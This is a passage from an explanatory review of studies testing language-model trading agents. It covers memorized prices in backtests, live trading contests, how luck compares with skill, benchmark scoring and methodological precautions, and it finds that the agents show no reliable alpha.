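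This fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it. All five systems use the same model, and the comparison has only one half-year on each side. Two periods with the same index return can also differ in how hard it was to pick the winning stocks.

In a second, more direct experiment in the paper, the researchers added the memory themselves by training two small open models on financial data for 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022. They then tested the models on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data that neither model had seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth.

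Remembering a period doesn't guarantee good returns in it, however. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested two of the same systems, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. The training data of models such as GPT-4o probably covered most of those years. The systems' developers had tested them over six months on five or six stocks. FinMem's developers reported a gain of 62% on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, while the stock lost 20%. When Li, Kim and colleagues reran this test with trading commissions, FinMem gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-4o mini.

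The next tests used companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock exchange, instead of hand-picked stocks. Tesla and Amazon are famous because they did well, so choosing them for a backtest uses hindsight. For randomly chosen companies, simply holding the stock earned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. For stocks that had recently been rising, FinAgent earned more than holding (14.0% against 9.9%), but its average Sharpe ratio was lower.

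Wang had six newer models trade 56 large US stocks in three periods, deciding after every fifth trading day and paying realistic costs. The table shows average returns when Wang hid the companies' names and the dates. The 2026 period runs from January to 11 November.

| Model | Training cutoff | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | February 2026 | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
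| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | – | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |

The agents look good in 2022, when the market fell, and mostly poor in the other two periods. The main reason is that they kept about half of their money in cash. To separate this from skill, analysts split a return into two parts:

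agent's return = α + β × market's return + luck

with both returns measured above a safe interest rate. Beta (β) shows how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and alpha (α) is what remains for skill. An agent that holds half its money in an index fund has a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of zero. Wang's version also adjusts for three investment styles, such as a preference for fast-growing companies.

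None of the 91 runs, including some with real names and dates, had an alpha distinguishable from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The trades did about as well as buying or selling a random stock from the same sector on the same day.

The models had memorized some of these prices. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. But its forecasts were no better with the companies' names than without them. The main difference was that it held more stock in runs with real names.

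In the 2020 crash, the agents did nearly the opposite of the one in the example. On average, they held 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked and 14% when it hit bottom. By the end of June, when prices had largely recovered, they held 42% in stocks.

*Profit Mirage* and Wang's study used different models, trading systems and stocks, so it isn't clear why memory seems to matter so much more in one than in the other. Other research also suggests that memory's effect varies with the task. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a model trained only on text published before the period it forecasts. A portfolio based on its forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without this restriction. More than half of those models' apparent success could therefore be genuine.

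### Live contests

In a live test, models can't rely on remembered prices because the prices don't exist yet. *Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, DeepFund, which ran from 17 March to 17 April 2025. Nine models each managed a simulated $100,000 and could buy five stocks, including Apple and Coca-Cola. In April the US government announced heavy tariffs and then paused them, and the S&P 500 lost 6.9% over the test period.

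Grok 3 mini gained 1.1%, and the other eight models lost between 1.9% and 8.1%. Seven of the nine beat the S&P 500, but eight did worse than their own buy-and-hold benchmark. The buy-and-hold benchmark is the fairer comparison, because the five stocks weren't typical of the index and some models held a lot of cash. Grok started with about 60% in cash, while DeepSeek-V3 immediately invested nearly 90% and lost 5.7%.

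Li, Shi and colleagues credit Grok with better use of news and better timing. But the price moved the right way after 12 of the 21 Grok trades they examined in detail, and random guessing would do at least that well a third of the time.

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first tested 32 trading methods, most of them older kinds of machine learning, on cryptocurrency prices from 2025. They then ran the best of each kind in simulated trading on a live exchange, and finally gave four of them real money to trade from 24 August to 21 September 2026. All stages included the exchange's fees of 0.05% to 0.10% per trade.

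Only one of the final four methods used a language model, Alibaba's Qwen. It was also the only one to make money, gaining 3.7% with real money over four weeks in which Bitcoin rose 11.6%. In simulated trading over the same weeks, Qwen gained 10.1%. Part of the gap may come from the prices it got. Across the four methods, the difference between the intended and actual price was about six times as large in real trading as in the simulation.

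The language-model methods did better on new prices than on old ones, the reverse of what *Profit Mirage* found. All six lost money in the 2025 backtest, and all five that advanced to simulated trading in June 2026 made money. But Bitcoin fell 8% in the first period and rose 30% in the second, so the difference is weak evidence about whether the models benefited from remembering old prices. Testing for that requires similar market conditions in both periods, which *Profit Mirage* had.

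Other live tests are similarly short or shorter. *PortBench* (2026) includes one of 12 trading days in July 2026. The University of Hong Kong's business school runs a contest for agents in live currency markets, described in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*

### Why a few weeks can't show skill

In Wang's study, luck typically moves an agent's measured alpha by about 7.2 percentage points over a year. Suppose an agent has a real advantage of 5% a year, which would be very valuable, and takes part in a four-week contest. The gain from skill shrinks in proportion to the time, but the effect of luck shrinks only with its square root. Four weeks is a thirteenth of a year, so

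skill: 5% / 13 = 0.4%

luck: 7.2% / √13 = 2.0%

In this test, the effect of luck is five times as large as the effect of skill. The test would have to last (2 × 7.2 / 5)² = 8.3 years for the effect of skill to be twice as large as that of luck, the usual standard for a significant result.

A contest with many entrants makes this worse, because people remember the winner. If nine agents had no skill and their luck was independent, the best would on average beat the return expected from its market exposure by about 3 points. Grok's beta in DeepFund was 0.42, so it would have been expected to lose about 2.9% when the S&P 500 fell. It gained 1.1%, about 4 points better than that. This isn't much more than the best of nine would achieve by luck, and luck probably mattered more than usual because the month was turbulent and there were only five stocks.

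Researchers can repeat backtests on prices after the cutoff, which is an advantage over live contests. In Wang's tests, two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A ranking based on one run per model would therefore often change if researchers repeated the runs.

### Manipulated markets

*TraderBench*, by Yuan, Xu and colleagues, tested 12 models on about 50 tasks, some of which simulate cryptocurrency trading with four increasing levels of market manipulation. The trading score depends only on results, measured by the return, the Sharpe ratio and the drawdown (the largest fall from a peak).

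Seven of the 12 models scored about 33 on cryptocurrency trading, and their scores changed by less than one point across the levels. A stable score here can mean that the agent isn't responding to prices, because the best trades may change when the market is manipulated. For example, an agent that bought once and never traded again might score the same at every level. In most of the tests of reworded tasks and faulty tools, a stable score is a good sign because the right answer stays the same.

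Yuan and colleagues conclude that these models follow fixed strategies. Seven different models got nearly the same score, which supports this, but a scoring rule that gives many poor strategies the same result could also explain the similar scores. The agents' trades would show which explanation is right. More reasoning time raised scores by 26 points on tasks that involve finding information, but by only 0.3 points on cryptocurrency trading.

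When *Profit Mirage* removed important news or replaced real prices with random ones, the five systems still made the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. The paper attributes this to memory, but a fixed habit, such as usually predicting a rise, would also explain it.

### How researchers run trading studies

Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, surveyed research up to September 2026 and found 80 studies that tested agents' trades in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. They counted how many reported four basic precautions:

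| Precaution | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Testing on later data than the data used to build the system | 50 of 80 |
| Including trading costs | 47 of 80 |
| Guarding against a list of stocks that contains only survivors | 48 of 80 |
| Stating how and when orders are filled | 47 of 80 |

At least 33 of the 80 studies therefore leave out one or more of these. The survey's recommendations on method build on the same practices. The first precaution isn't enough for a language model, because data that is new to the trading system may still be older than the model's training cutoff.

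Wang's results show how much timing and trading costs can matter. One simple rule buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. It seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when Wang used the minute of publication. Many companies publish their results after the market closes, so matching by date let the rule trade at prices set before the news came out. In another test, GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines weakly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-rated stocks were replaced each day, and a cost of 0.027% per purchase or sale would have erased the gain.

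Wang recommends that benchmarks use publication times and run each model several times, and that developers report alpha as well as returns.

### Efficient markets or weak agents

Failing to beat the market doesn't by itself show that agents generalise badly. Most professional fund managers also trail their index over the long run. If prices already reflect public information, even a perfect reader of the news can't profit from it, whereas a programming task has a solution that a good enough agent will find.

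Some of Wang's findings support this. The agents were good at picking out important news, and were several times as likely to buy a stock after good earnings news as when there was no good news about it. But they could trade only at the next morning's opening price, and by then most of the price change had already happened. Removing the headlines didn't measurably lower their returns. Li, Kim and colleagues also see their results as consistent with efficient markets.

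Wang also reports that a simple trend-following rule beat every model's average return in 2020 and 2026. It was one of five rules in the comparison, and the other four all trailed the S&P 500 in 2026. Picking the best rule after seeing the results is another form of hindsight, so this rule's success doesn't show that the agents missed an easy profit.

Market efficiency can explain an alpha of about zero before costs, but not losses from needless trading. FinMem's commissions were proportionally five to nine times as high as FinAgent's, and its alpha was negative in both settings where Li, Kim and colleagues measured it. An agent could have earned the market's return by buying an index fund and holding it.

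The agents were much more dependable at following instructions. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points, and the largest fall in the portfolio's value was 9.4 points smaller. A firm that already has a sound strategy might use an agent to carry it out, even if the agent can't find a profitable strategy of its own.
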